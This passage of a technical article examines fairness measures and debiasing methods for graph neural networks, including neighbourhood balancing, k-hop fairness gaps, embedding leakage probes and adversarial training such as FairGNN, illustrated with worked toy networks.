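$$q = \frac{D_A}{D_A + D_B}$$

Everyone can therefore have the same mix of contacts only if group A's share of each person's contacts equals its share of all connections. If both groups have the same average number of contacts, this is group A's share of the population, and everyone in the example above would have 10% of their contacts in the minority. It would then be no easier to infer a person's group from their contacts than under equal numbers. Population shares are the better default for existing social networks, although an analyst might still prefer equal numbers to give a model enough data about a small group.

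The same counting argument underlies the sociologist Peter Blau's rule that members of smaller groups have proportionally more ties outside their group. *Theories of Ego Network Homogeneity*, a chapter of the textbook *Social Networks*, illustrates the rule with marriages in the United States. In 2013, 58% of married American Indians and 7% of married white people had a spouse of another race. Like assortativity, these figures depend on group size as well as preference.

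### Separate neighbour lists

A model can avoid the constraint by giving each node its own list of neighbours for message passing. Person 6 can then be on person 1's list without person 1 being on person 6's. The lists no longer describe one undirected network, so the two counts of cross-group edges can differ.

The imbalance then shifts to how often the model uses each person's data. If all 1,000 people have lists of ten majority and ten minority members, each minority member appears on 100 lists on average and each majority member on about 11. An error in a minority member's record therefore affects about nine times as many embeddings as an error in a majority member's record.

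Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, use separate neighbour lists and shorten them. Before each pass over the training data, their method samples a subset of each node's neighbourhood, including the node itself, with equal numbers from both groups. They prove that the group-related part of the embeddings has the same centre in both groups if every node averages over the same ratio of groups. The proof allows any ratio, including population shares. They chose one to one because an extreme ratio would remove too many edges, but one to one also removes many edges when the minority is small. For example, a majority member with nine majority contacts and one minority contact would keep only about two of the ten.

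The two example networks show when deletion works. In network 1, a balanced sample for person 1 contains person 5 and one member of group A, so its average is 0. The same holds for everyone, so the gap between the groups vanishes after one round, while ordinary averaging leaves a gap of 1. In network 2, balanced samples bring persons 3, 4, 7 and 8 to 0. But persons 1 and 2 have no group B neighbours and stay at +1, and persons 5 and 6 stay at −1. The gap between the group averages is still 1, only slightly less than the 1.2 left by ordinary averaging.

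Lin and colleagues' method samples neighbours, favouring those whose own surroundings are balanced. On Pokec-z, it reduced the statistical parity gap from 8.9 points to 0.7, while accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.9%. With uniform sampling the gap was 5.0 points, so much of the reduction came from considering the neighbours' own surroundings. On a smaller network of basketball players, the method reduced the gap only from 4.0 to 3.9 points, and accuracy fell by more than four points.

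More recent methods replace neighbours instead of only deleting them. *Incorporating Fairness in Neighborhood Graphs for Fair Spectral Clustering* (2025) does this in networks built by linking each data point to the points most similar to it. If a point has too few neighbours from some group, the algorithm replaces neighbours from the point's own group with points from other groups until the neighbourhood meets the target. These edges record only similarity, so changing them does not misrepresent anyone's actual relationships, but it does link less similar points.

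*Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025) describes a method that keeps cross-group edges and pairs each same-group neighbour with a counterpart from another group. If edges to these counterparts replaced all same-group edges in a two-group network, each node's neighbours would all belong to the other group, so the entropy would be 0. The result therefore depends on how training combines the altered network with the original.

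### Whether exact fairness is hard to compute

In their survey, Chen and colleagues state that exact neighbourhood fairness is NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient algorithm for it probably doesn't exist. They give no proof, only an illustration in which an algorithm balances one node after another and the edges it adds for one node upset the balance of others. This is a good reason not to balance nodes one at a time, but it does not rule out a better procedure.

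For two groups there is one, if the task is to balance every neighbourhood with the fewest added and deleted edges. Draw a second network on the same people. In it, connect two people from different groups if they have an edge in the original, and connect two people from the same group if they do not. A person in a group of $n$ with $a$ own-group contacts and $b$ other-group contacts has

$$b + (n - 1 - a)$$

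contacts in the second network, which equals $n - 1$ exactly when $a = b$. Each edit to the original changes the same pair in the second network. The task is therefore to give everyone in the second network a prescribed number of contacts with the fewest edits. According to *Editing to a Graph of Given Degrees* (2013), that problem has a polynomial-time solution when the only permitted edits are adding and deleting edges.

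In network 1, everyone has two contacts in the second network and needs three. One edit can help at most two people, so eight people need at least four edits. Adding 1-6, 2-5, 3-8 and 4-7 to the original is enough and gives everyone two contacts in each group.

This argument does not cover three or more groups, where the problem may still be hard. Under it, a person with no contacts also counts as balanced, so a practical version would need a minimum number of contacts.

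### FairNeigh

Chen, Rossi and colleagues turned their criteria into a training method, FairNeigh, which builds a separate list for each node. The method first calculates how many neighbours each group lacks. For exact fairness, this number is

$$n_{is} = |N_i^{s_{\max}}| - |N_i^{s}|$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the most common group among the node's neighbours. FairNeigh then adds that many nodes from each group, drawn from anywhere in the network.

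The main experiments used a variant for link prediction that balances only the two most common groups. It picks new neighbours from people two steps away, with a probability proportional to the number of contacts they share with the node. In network 1, person 1 has neighbours 2, 4 and 5 and needs one more from group B. Persons 6 and 8 are the candidates, and the method is equally likely to pick either because each shares two contacts with person 1. In network 2, person 1 needs two more neighbours and gets persons 7 and 8. A person would get no new neighbours if everyone within two steps belonged to the same group. The variant also does not meet the relaxed criterion for a node whose own group is not among the two most common.

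A second stage thins the lists at random, using three settings between 0 and 1:

- New neighbours from the node's own group pass with probability $\alpha$, and new neighbours from other groups with probability $1-\alpha$.
- Original neighbours then pass with probability $\beta$, and new ones with probability $1-\beta$.
- Finally, neighbours from other groups pass with probability $\delta$, and neighbours from the node's own group with probability $1-\delta$.

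This stage can undo the balance. In one tuning experiment, Chen and colleagues fixed $\delta$ at 0.25 and found the highest accuracy at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.9$. With these values, person 1 in network 1 keeps on average 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.35 neighbours from group A and (0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) × 0.25 = 0.24 from group B. Group A's share of the expected total is then 85%, up from 67% before the method was applied. At $\alpha = \beta = 0.3$, which gave the best fairness in that experiment, its share is 69%.

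The motivation for FairNeigh is the finding that about 90% of neighbourhoods in the citation network Cora have an entropy of 0. However, Cora's groups are topics, and papers have good reason to cite others on the same topic. Papers also have only about four neighbours on average, so many have too few for a diverse neighbourhood. After rewiring, about 90% of neighbourhoods scored 0.8 or more. That score can't be interpreted without the base of the logarithm, since a neighbourhood split evenly between two of the seven topics scores 1 with base 2 but only 0.36 with base 7.

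Link prediction results varied widely between networks. The table compares the dyadic parity gap, in percentage points, for FairNeigh and an ordinary graph convolutional network.

| Network | Groups | Homophily ratio | AUC, ordinary | AUC, FairNeigh | Parity gap, ordinary | Parity gap, FairNeigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7 | 0.81 | 0.839 | 0.900 | 37.0 | 40.9 |
| Citeseer | 6 | 0.74 | 0.842 | 0.894 | 37.0 | 38.8 |
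| Retweet | 2 | 0.98 | 0.716 | 0.730 | 47.4 | 29.2 |
| Gene | 2 | 0.83 | 0.646 | 0.652 | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| WebKB | 5 | 0.20 | 0.567 | 0.634 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Facebook | 2 | 0.62 | 0.709 | 0.754 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The clearest success was on Retweet, a network of Twitter users grouped by political view. The parity gap fell by 18 points, and the difference in error rates between within-group and cross-group links fell from 45.9 to 5.7 points. FairAdj reached a smaller parity gap of 5.4, but its link predictions were not much better than chance, with an AUC of 0.577.

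The parity gap rose on Cora and Citeseer. The thinning stage could be part of the reason if the main experiments used settings like those in the tuning experiment. Balancing two topics out of six or seven could also have contributed.

Chen and colleagues report an average improvement in parity of 108.9% over the ordinary network. Most of this comes from the Facebook dataset, where the gap fell from 0.54 to 0.09 points. They measured improvement as the old gap divided by the new one, minus one, so a drop of only 0.45 points counts as a 500% improvement. Without Facebook, the average is about 30%.

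Balance probably explains little of the gains in AUC. The method adds to the training data pairs of people who share many contacts, and such pairs are likely to be among the held-out links. A test that added the same number of these pairs without regard to group would separate the two effects.

The embeddings showed a similar contrast between networks. A probe's score for guessing the group fell from 0.65 to 0.51 (close to chance) on Gene, but only from 0.79 to 0.77 on Cora.

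In link classification, where the model labels the type of contact between 75 patients and staff in a hospital, FairNeigh also reduced the parity gap from 28 points to 0.4. The AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.63, but it varied by 0.11 to 0.13 between runs, so the rise could be noise.

### Fairness beyond immediate neighbours

A person's direct contacts are only part of what matters in link prediction, because sites mostly recommend people further away. Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, object that dyadic parity treats all cross-group links as equally valuable. A model can therefore satisfy dyadic parity by proposing more links among people whose contacts are already mixed. In network 2, for instance, a model that recommends friends of friends could connect persons 1 and 2 to persons 7 and 8, but never to persons 5 and 6, who are equally cut off on the other side.

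Their alternative compares groups at a fixed distance. Let $N^{(k)}(v)$ be the set of nodes exactly $k$ steps (hops) from node $v$. For each member of group $s$ with at least one such node, take the share of $N^{(k)}(v)$ that belongs to group $s'$, and call the average over these members $\phi^{(k)}_{s \to s'}$. The structural gap is the largest difference between two groups' average exposure to any one group:

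$$NB^{(k)} = \max_{s}\ \max_{s_1 \neq s_2} \left|\phi^{(k)}_{s_1 \to s} - \phi^{(k)}_{s_2 \to s}\right|$$

With two groups this simplifies to

$$NB^{(k)} = \left|\phi^{(k)}_{A \to A} + \phi^{(k)}_{B \to B} - 1\right|$$

At one hop, $\phi_{A \to A}$ and $\phi_{B \to B}$ are the average own-group shares. They are 2/3 in network 1 and (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/4 = 3/4 in network 2, so the structural gaps are 1/3 and 1/2. In network 1, the gap equals the assortativity because everyone has the same number of contacts. The structural gap weights all people equally, whereas assortativity gives more weight to people with many contacts, who in network 2 are also those with mixed contacts.

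At two hops, person 1 reaches persons 3, 6 and 8 in network 1 and persons 3, 7 and 8 in network 2. One of the three is from group A in each network, and everyone else has the same mix, so both gaps are |1/3 + 1/3 − 1| = 1/3. The direction has reversed because people at this distance mostly belong to the other group. The absolute value in the definition hides this reversal, so the table below restores the sign.

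| Measure | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with an exactly fair neighbourhood | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Average neighbourhood entropy | 0.918 | 0.5 |
| Average own-group share | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Gap at one hop | +1/3 | +1/2 |
| Gap at two hops | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Gap at three hops | −1 | −1 |

The reversal happens because the groups are small. Each person has only three fellow group members, so if most of them are direct contacts, few are left at greater distances. A large gap at a distant hop may therefore be a result of homophily nearby, not a separate problem. The gap can also be based on very few people. At three hops, each person in network 1 reaches one other person, and half the people in network 2 reach nobody. Marey and colleagues reduce this second problem by analysing only hops at which at least half of the nodes have someone to reach.

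The structural gap also avoids the two errors of entropy described earlier. One of the toy networks in *k-hop Fairness* has two connected hubs, one from each group, each with $n$ further contacts from each group. Almost everyone has a single contact, so the average entropy is close to 0. But that contact is equally likely to belong to either group, and the one-hop gap is only $1/(2n+1)^2$. For $n = 5$, the average entropy is 0.09 and the gap is 0.008. Two other toy networks have the same number of edges of each type, and therefore the same assortativity, but their one-hop gaps approach 1/2 and 1/4 as $n$ grows.

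### Gaps in predicted links

To measure a model's predictions, Marey and colleagues replace the share of each group at distance $k$ with the predicted link probabilities. For a model $h$, node $v$'s exposure to group $s$ is

$$f_s^{(k)}(v) = \frac{1}{|N^{(k)}(v)|} \sum_{u \in N^{(k)}(v),\ u \in s} h(v,u)$$

The predicted gap $NF^{(k)}$ then compares group averages of this exposure in the same way as the structural gap.

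When three standard link predictors were trained on four real networks and one synthetic network, the hops with the largest structural gaps mostly had the largest predicted gaps too. Gaps were usually largest at one hop, but the political blog network had a second peak at four hops. On that network, a graph convolutional network had predicted gaps of 0.56, 0.29, 0.12 and 0.22 at one, two, three and four hops.

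Part of this agreement follows from the definitions. If a model gives every pair at distance $k$ the same probability $c$, then the predicted gap is exactly $c$ times the structural gap, even though the model ignores group. On Citeseer, for example, four of the fairness-aware models tested had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.52, so they could barely tell links from non-links, but their predicted gaps were almost identical at every hop, falling from about 0.30 at one hop to 0.10 at six. An analyst can use the structural gap to decide which distances to examine, but a high predicted gap is not by itself evidence that a model favours one group. Comparing it with the value for a constant predictor would show what the model adds.

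### Side effects of reducing a gap at one distance

Marey and colleagues tried to reduce the structural gap at a chosen hop by adding edges. At each step, their algorithm estimates how every missing edge would change the gap and adds the one it estimates would reduce it most. New edges shorten paths throughout the network, so they also change which nodes are two or three hops away. On the political blogs, lowering the two-hop gap also lowered the one-hop gap but raised the gap at three hops. The pattern differed between networks, and for some target hops the algorithm found no edge that helped.

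The researchers summarise these side effects by correlating the gaps at different hops during the rewiring, and report p-values below 0.01. These p-values mean little, because any two quantities that drift steadily over many steps will correlate strongly. The direction of each change is still informative.

The four edges that balance network 1 (1-6, 2-5, 3-8 and 4-7) have a side effect of this kind. They reduce the one-hop gap from 1/3 to 0 and bring everyone within two steps of each other, but the two-hop gap stays at 1/3. So a network can have perfectly fair neighbourhoods while the friends of friends a site might recommend still come mostly from one group.

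The alternative is to leave the network unchanged and adjust the predictions. Marey and colleagues change the predicted probabilities only for pairs at distance $k$, minimising the predicted gap plus a penalty for large changes. Since each pair has only one distance, correcting one hop does not affect the gaps at the others, at least on the training network. The drop in AUC varied by hop. The table gives results for the graph convolutional network on the political blogs, where the AUC before adjustment was 0.89.

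| Target | Predicted gap before | Predicted gap after | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Two hops | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Four hops | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.88 |

The one-hop correction does not reduce the model's predictive power because it only changes the scores of links that already exist in the training network. This also limits its practical value, since a site has no need to recommend existing contacts. The two-hop correction affects the pairs that a site is most likely to recommend, but here it removed most of the model's predictive power and increased the equal opportunity gap between within-group and cross-group links by 31 points. The trade-off was much milder on part of the Pokec network, where the two-hop gap for node2vec fell from 0.26 to 0.06 and the AUC fell only from 0.79 to 0.77.

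Calculating both gaps requires the distance between every pair of people, so the computation grows with the square of the number of people. The largest network in these experiments had 3,264 nodes and took about a second per hop on a laptop. A network of a million people has roughly 100,000 times as many pairs, so an analyst would have to estimate the gaps from a sample of people or from approximate distances.

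## Embedding-level fairness and what learned vectors reveal about group membership

Two models trained on the same graph can retain different amounts of information about its neighbourhoods, because each learns its own weights for features and neighbours. Embedding-level measures therefore examine the vectors a trained model produces. They matter most when several products share one set of embeddings, as LinkedIn's products do.

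### Independence, and two ways to depart from it

The usual goal is that embeddings have the same distribution in every group:

$$P(z \mid s) = P(z \mid s') \quad \text{for all groups } s, s'$$

Here $z$ is the embedding. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, express the same condition as zero mutual information, $I(z; s) = 0$. Mutual information is the average number of bits the embedding reveals about the group. For two groups of equal size, it ranges from 0 to 1.

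One round of averaging in the two example networks shows why a single number can't describe every departure from independence. Each person's embedding here is the average of their neighbours' values, excluding their own because the feature in this example is the group itself. In network 1, person 1 has neighbours with values +1, +1 and −1, so their embedding is +1/3. Everyone else in group A also gets +1/3, and everyone in group B gets −1/3. In network 2, persons 1 and 2 get +1, persons 5 and 6 get −1, and the other four get 0.

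The gap between the group means is 2/3 in network 1 and 1 in network 2. The AUC of a probe that uses the embedding as its score is the fraction of pairs, each with one member of group A and one of group B, in which the member of A has the higher value, with ties counted as half. In network 1, the member of A has the higher value in all 16 pairs, so the AUC is 1. In network 2, this holds for 12 pairs and the other four are ties, so the AUC is (12 + 2)/16 = 0.875.

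The two measures rank the networks in opposite order because the mean gap depends on how far apart the group means are, while the AUC depends on how much the groups overlap. The groups in network 1 are close together but don't overlap, so a threshold at 0 identifies everyone's group. In network 2, persons 1, 2, 5 and 6 are far apart, but two people from each group share the value 0, and no classifier can separate them. Multiplying all embeddings by ten would multiply the mean gap by ten and leave the AUC unchanged. The AUC is the better measure of disclosure, but the mean gap matters for predictions because a linear final layer passes it on to the average scores.

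### The representation bias score

Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, turned the probe into a standard score. They train a classifier to predict the group from the embeddings of some nodes and test it on the rest. With more than two groups, they calculate one AUC per group and average them, weighting each group by its size:

$$RB = \sum_{s} \frac{|V_s|}{|V|}\,\mathrm{AUC}_s$$

$V$ is the set of all nodes, and $V_s$ is the set of nodes in group $s$. $\mathrm{AUC}_s$ is the probability that the probe gives a random member of group $s$ a higher score for that group than it gives a random non-member. With two groups, the score is the probe's AUC.

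The formula printed in *DeBayes* weights each group by $1/|V_s|$, which contradicts the accompanying text, where the weight is proportional to group size. Chen and colleagues repeat the error in their survey. For network 1, the printed formula gives 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5, the value for no leakage, although the probe identifies everyone's group correctly. With 400 people in each group, it would give 0.005.

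The corrected score can still hide how well the probe identifies a small group. Suppose two groups each make up 49% of a network and a third makes up 2%. If the probe always recognises members of the third group but can't tell the other two apart, the score is only 0.53. Analysts should therefore also report the AUC for each group.

### Distances between whole distributions

A probe must be trained, and its AUC is awkward to use as a penalty in a model's loss because small changes in the embeddings often leave the ranking unchanged. Distances between the groups' distributions are easier to add.

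The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one group's embeddings would have to move to match the other's. In network 1, each embedding in group A has to move 2/3. In network 2, the best plan moves the embeddings at 1 to 0 and those at 0 to −1, so the distance is 1. Here it equals the mean gap because all the movement is in one direction.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarity within groups with similarity between them:

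$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z_A, z_A') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z_B, z_B') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z_A, z_B)$$

The function $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. MMD² is roughly proportional to the squared gap between the group means when the bandwidth is large, but mainly reflects how much the groups overlap when it is small. The choice of bandwidth can therefore reverse a comparison between networks, as it does for the examples in the table below.

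Distance correlation starts from the distances between all pairs of people, once for their embeddings and once for their groups (0 for the same group, 1 for different groups). Subtracting the row and column means from each matrix and adding back the overall mean gives matrices $A$ and $B$. The squared correlation is then

$$\mathcal{R}^2 = \frac{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl} B_{kl}}{\sqrt{\sum_{k,l} A_{kl}^2 \, \sum_{k,l} B_{kl}^2}}$$

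| Measure after one round of averaging | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between group means | 0.67 | 1 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.67 | 1 |
| MMD², bandwidth 1 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| MMD², bandwidth 0.5 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| Squared distance correlation | 1 | 0.45 |
| Mutual information, in bits | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC of the probe | 1 | 0.875 |

Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, prefer distance-based dependence because ordinary covariance misses non-linear relationships, mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and outliers can distort the Wasserstein distance. Their method also handles several sensitive attributes at once. Their penalty is the distance covariance, the numerator of the distance correlation. They describe it as scale-invariant, but only the correlation is. A model can halve the squared distance covariance by halving all its embeddings, without hiding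 anyone's group. The sample value of either measure is also usually above zero even when embedding and group are independent, so an analyst should compare it with the value after shuffling the group labels.

A related measure, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), extends MMD to any number of groups. With two groups, it equals MMD² times a factor proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of one group. The same difference between distributions therefore adds about one-eighth as much to HSIC when the minority is 10% of the population as when the groups are equal, so a penalty tuned on balanced data may be too weak on imbalanced data.

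### What a probe can prove

A probe that predicts group membership well for people it was not trained on proves that the embeddings contain group information, but a failed probe is much weaker evidence that they don't, because a stronger one might succeed. Suppose everyone in group A has an embedding of 0, while half of group B is at +1 and half at −1. The group means are equal and a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe that uses the distance from zero classifies everyone correctly. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026) gives the same warning about probes of language-model representations.

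An AUC below 0.5 doesn't mean that embeddings are especially fair. If a probe reliably scores 0.3, reversing its predictions gives 0.7, so the embeddings do leak group membership. More often, a low value is noise. With 50 test nodes from each group and no leakage, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.06.

The test procedure can also push the AUC below 0.5. Suppose all eight people have the same embedding, and an analyst leaves out one person at a time and trains a probe on the other seven. The probe can only learn the groups' shares, so the probability it gives of being in A is 3/7 for a left-out member of A and 4/7 for a left-out member of B. The AUC is 0, although the embeddings contain no information about group membership.

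### Adversarial training and FairGNN

Adversarial training builds the probe into the model. One network learns the task while a second, the adversary, learns to predict the group from the first network's embeddings, and the first network also learns to make the adversary fail. Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, introduced the best-known version for graph neural networks, FairGNN. They assumed that a platform knows the group of only a few users, so they added an estimator for the rest. Training then works as follows:

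1. The estimator, a separate graph convolutional network, learns from the nodes with known groups and fills in an estimate $\hat{s}$ for the others.
2. The classifier computes an embedding $h$ for every node and predicts the node's label from it.
3. The adversary adjusts its weights to predict $\hat{s}$ from $h$ more accurately.
4. The classifier adjusts its weights to predict the labels better and to make the adversary's predictions worse.
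5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the results settle.

The classifier and the adversary pursue opposite goals for the same quantity, which gives a minimax objective:

$$\min_{\theta_G} \max_{\theta_A}\; L_C + \beta \Big( \mathbb{E}_{h \mid \hat{s}=1}[\log f_A(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{h \mid \hat{s}=0}[\log(1 - f_A(h))] \Big)$$

$L_C$ is the classification loss, $f_A(h)$ is the adversary's estimate of the probability that a node belongs to group 1, $\beta$ sets the weight of fairness, and $\theta_G$ and $\theta_A$ are the parameters of the classifier and the adversary. The paper's full objective has a minus sign before the adversarial term, which is correct only if that term is the adversary's loss. Earlier, the paper defines the term as the adversary's log-likelihood.

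The expression in brackets measures how much the two groups' embedding distributions overlap. With the best possible adversary and two groups of equal size, it equals $2(I-1)\ln 2$, where $I$ is the mutual information in bits. For the embeddings in the table, it is 0 in network 1 and −0.69 in network 2. It reaches its minimum of −1.39 only when the two distributions are identical.

This result assumes an adversary that can learn any function, but the adversary in the experiments was linear. A linear adversary can do no better than chance once the group means are equal, so it can enforce equal means but not independence. It would not detect the group information in the example where group B is split between +1 and −1.

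The estimator relies on a further assumption. Dai and Wang prove that estimated groups are sufficient if the estimator is better than random and if, among people of the same true group, the estimate is independent of the embedding. Under these conditions,

$$p(h \mid \hat{s}=1) - p(h \mid \hat{s}=0) = c\,\big[p(h \mid s=1) - p(h \mid s=0)\big]$$

where $c = P(s=1 \mid \hat{s}=1) - P(s=1 \mid \hat{s}=0)$. If 80% of the people estimated to be in group 1 belong there, and 20% of the others do, then the adversary sees 60% of the true difference. Errors weaken the signal without changing where it disappears.

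Dai and Wang argue that the independence condition generally holds because the estimator and the classifier share no parameters. But both use the same features and edges. A member of group B whose contacts are all in group A is likely to get both the wrong estimate and an embedding typical of group A. The estimate and the embedding are therefore related even among people of the same group, so the proof gives reason to expect that rough estimates will help but does not guarantee it.

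In experiments on Pokec-z, where the sensitive attribute was region, the researchers used the known regions of only 200 of about 68,000 users. The estimator reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for a version that ignored the edges. FairGNN reduced the statistical parity gap of a graph convolutional network from 9.9 points to 0.9, while accuracy fell only from 70.2% to 70.0%. *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (2025) describes a newer method that also adjusts each node's influence on the fairness loss according to how confident the model is.

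### Why adversarial training is unstable

Ordinary training lowers one loss, but in adversarial training each network changes the other's loss, and this can go wrong in two common ways.

In adversarial training, the classifier and the adversary can circle around the solution instead of reaching it. Suppose that embeddings have one dimension, the gap between group means is $g$ and a linear adversary has weight $w$. When $w$ is small, the adversarial term is approximately a constant plus $wg/2$. If $g$ is positive, the adversary raises $w$ and the classifier lowers $g$. But $w$ is still positive when $g$ reaches zero, so the classifier keeps lowering $g$ until it is negative. The adversary then starts lowering $w$, and the cycle continues. If both take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\eta$, their distance from the solution grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \eta^2/4}$ at each step. The terms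 that the approximation leaves out can dampen the cycle, but whether they do depends on the settings.

A very strong adversary causes the opposite problem. In network 1, the best possible adversary identifies everyone's group whether the groups are at ±1/3 or at ±0.01. Moving the groups closer together does not reduce its success, so the classifier gets no signal that it is improving.

Dai and Wang responded by adding a penalty on the absolute covariance between the estimated group and the prediction, which needs no adversary. On Pokec-z, the parity gap was larger when they left out either this penalty or the adversary. Bose and Hamilton instead updated the adversary five times for each update of the main model, because fewer updates gave too weak a signal.

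Later comparisons suggest that the problem remained. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement*, ran FairGNN five times on another version of Pokec-z and found an average parity gap of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.8. On a credit data set, FairGNN's gap was 12.6 points, compared with 10.2 for an ordinary graph convolutional network. Adversarial training is still used. *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing* (2025), for instance, uses it as the second stage of its method.

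DeBayes doesn't use an adversary. It fits embeddings together with a prior, a baseline probability for each possible link. During training, the prior already accounts for how many contacts each person has in each group. In network 2, for example, the expected counts for person 1 under this prior would be two contacts in group A and none in group B, so the embedding doesn't need to encode that preference. For prediction, the method switches to a prior based only on each person's total number of contacts. Buyl and De Bie point out that this switch is needed even if the embeddings are unbiased, because the training prior would bring the group preference back into the predictions.

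### Filters and masks

Bose and Hamilton designed their method for a user who presses a button that asks a site to ignore their gender. Another user might want the site to ignore age as well. Training a separate model for every combination of $K$ attributes would take up to $2^K$ models, so they train one filter $f_k$ per attribute and average the outputs for the chosen set $S$:

$$z_u^{S} = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{k \in S} f_k(z_u)$$

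If the age filter left gender information in its output, the average would still reveal gender. The method therefore samples random sets of attributes during training and applies one adversary for each attribute in the set to the combined output.

On MovieLens, a data set of film ratings, a new probe predicted users' gender with an AUC of 0.71 without filters and 0.51 with the filters for gender, age and occupation. The filters also raised the typical error in predicted ratings from 0.87 to 1.01 on a five-point scale. For age, the probe's score fell from 0.41 to 0.31, below the 0.37 from always guessing the most common age group. Here again, a score below the baseline shows a failing probe and not additional fairness. The new probe had the same capacity as the adversary, so the test doesn't rule out leakage to a stronger probe.

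Filtering each attribute separately also leaves combinations of attributes exposed. An embedding that records only whether a person is either a young woman or an older man can be independent of sex and of age, each taken alone, and still narrow the four combinations down to two.

Feature masking intervenes earlier, by removing input features associated with the group. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Mitigating Sensitive Attribute Leakage*, found that message passing can change which features should be removed. Averaging over neighbours reduces the variation within groups, but less for features on which neighbours are similar. A feature that starts with a weak link to the group can therefore end up more strongly linked to it than other features are.

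The FairVGNN paper tested feature masking on German credit data by masking the four features most correlated with gender. For a graph convolutional network, the statistical parity gap was 35.2 points without masking, 11.4 when the features were chosen by their original correlation, and 8.3 when they were chosen by their correlation after message passing. The AUC for the label fell from 0.741 without masking to 0.738 and 0.728, respectively. On a second credit data set, both selection rules gave the same result and hardly reduced the gap. The full FairVGNN method learns the mask with an adversary and also limits the model's weights on the masked features.

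### Probing embeddings after debiasing

Recent studies have trained new probes on embeddings that were supposed to be fair. Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, applied adversarial debiasing, filters, projection and edge weighting to several graph neural networks on the Pokec and basketball data. They report that a simple probe predicted the group with consistent accuracy across models, data sets and methods. This suggests that the methods removed little group information, but accuracy is a poor measure when groups differ in size. In Dai and Wang's version of Pokec-z, always guessing the larger region is right for 65% of users. A probe whose accuracy stays near 65% may not have found any group information even before debiasing. Reporting the AUC would have made this clear.

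Stronger evidence comes from data other than graphs. *FairSplit* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on tabular and image data. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each group, for the embeddings that each method's classifier uses. Adult contains census records with two groups, and COMPAS contains criminal justice records with four groups, so chance for COMPAS is 25%.

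| Method | Adult, linear probe | Adult, neural probe | COMPAS, linear probe | COMPAS, neural probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness training | 71.7% | 79.1% | 45.1% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 80.0% | 80.1% | 48.7% | 47.8% |
| FairSplit | 60.5% | 78.5% | 25.3% | 35.2% |

On COMPAS, a linear probe detects no group information after FairSplit, but a neural probe still detects some. On Adult, the neural probe did about equally well on all nine methods compared. Adversarial debiasing even made group membership easier for a linear probe to detect. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a logistic regression recovered considerable attribute information after adversarial training, although usually less as the adversary's weight increased. It cites a similar earlier result by Elazar and Goldberg and gives the adversaries'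 limited capacity and the attributes' correlation with the prediction target as likely reasons.

These results show that an adversary's failure to predict group membership during training is not good evidence that the embeddings are independent of it, though they don't show that every debiased graph embedding leaks this information. A better test is to train new probes of increasing strength after the model is final.

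### Lost signal and the reply from disentanglement

The main objection to independence is that it removes useful information when group and label are correlated. In the example networks, three of four people in group A are qualified, against one of four in group B. If an embedding contained only the true label, a probe that ranked qualified people as more likely to belong to group A would have an AUC of 0.75. Embeddings that allow perfect predictions therefore leak at least this much about group membership.

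Conversely, Shkabrii and colleagues note that under full independence the error rates in the two groups must sum to at least the difference in base rates, the shares of people whose true label is positive. Here the difference is 1/2, so any classifier makes at least two mistakes among the eight people. In an experiment on photographs, they varied the difference in base rates between women and men from 5 to 45 points and kept the task and settings fixed. Their method's loss in average precision rose from 0.9 to 6.7 points.

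Zhu and colleagues reply that a model can separate group information from the rest without erasing everything related to it. Their method, FairSAD, divides each embedding into four parts, or channels. A small network estimates which channel best explains each edge, and message passing runs separately in each channel. Training penalises distance correlation between channels, which should concentrate group information in one of them. A learned mask then shrinks the dimensions that vary with the group. On Pokec-z, FairSAD had a parity gap of 1.0 point and an AUC of 0.763 for the label, compared with 3.9 points and 0.764 for an ordinary graph convolutional network.

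The theory behind this is weaker than the results. Zhu and colleagues claim that if the channels are independent of one another, at most one can be related to the group, but this isn't true in general. For example, if two channels are independent coin flips and a person belongs to group A exactly when both show heads, each channel is related to the group. The claim does hold for two groups if the channels are also independent within each group, but the training objective doesn't require that.

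The benefit of separation also varied between datasets. On Pokec-z, separation without the mask left a gap of 4.2 points, no better than the ordinary network's. On the similar Pokec-n data, separation contributed more than the mask did. *Disentangling, Amplifying, and Debiasing* (2024) goes further and splits the embedding into separate parts for bias from attributes, from structure and from the interaction between the two.

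Disentanglement can preserve signal that an adversary would remove unnecessarily, but it still faces a trade-off when information is both predictive and specific to a group. Leaving that information in the embedding for the classifier to use leaks group membership, and masking it reduces accuracy.

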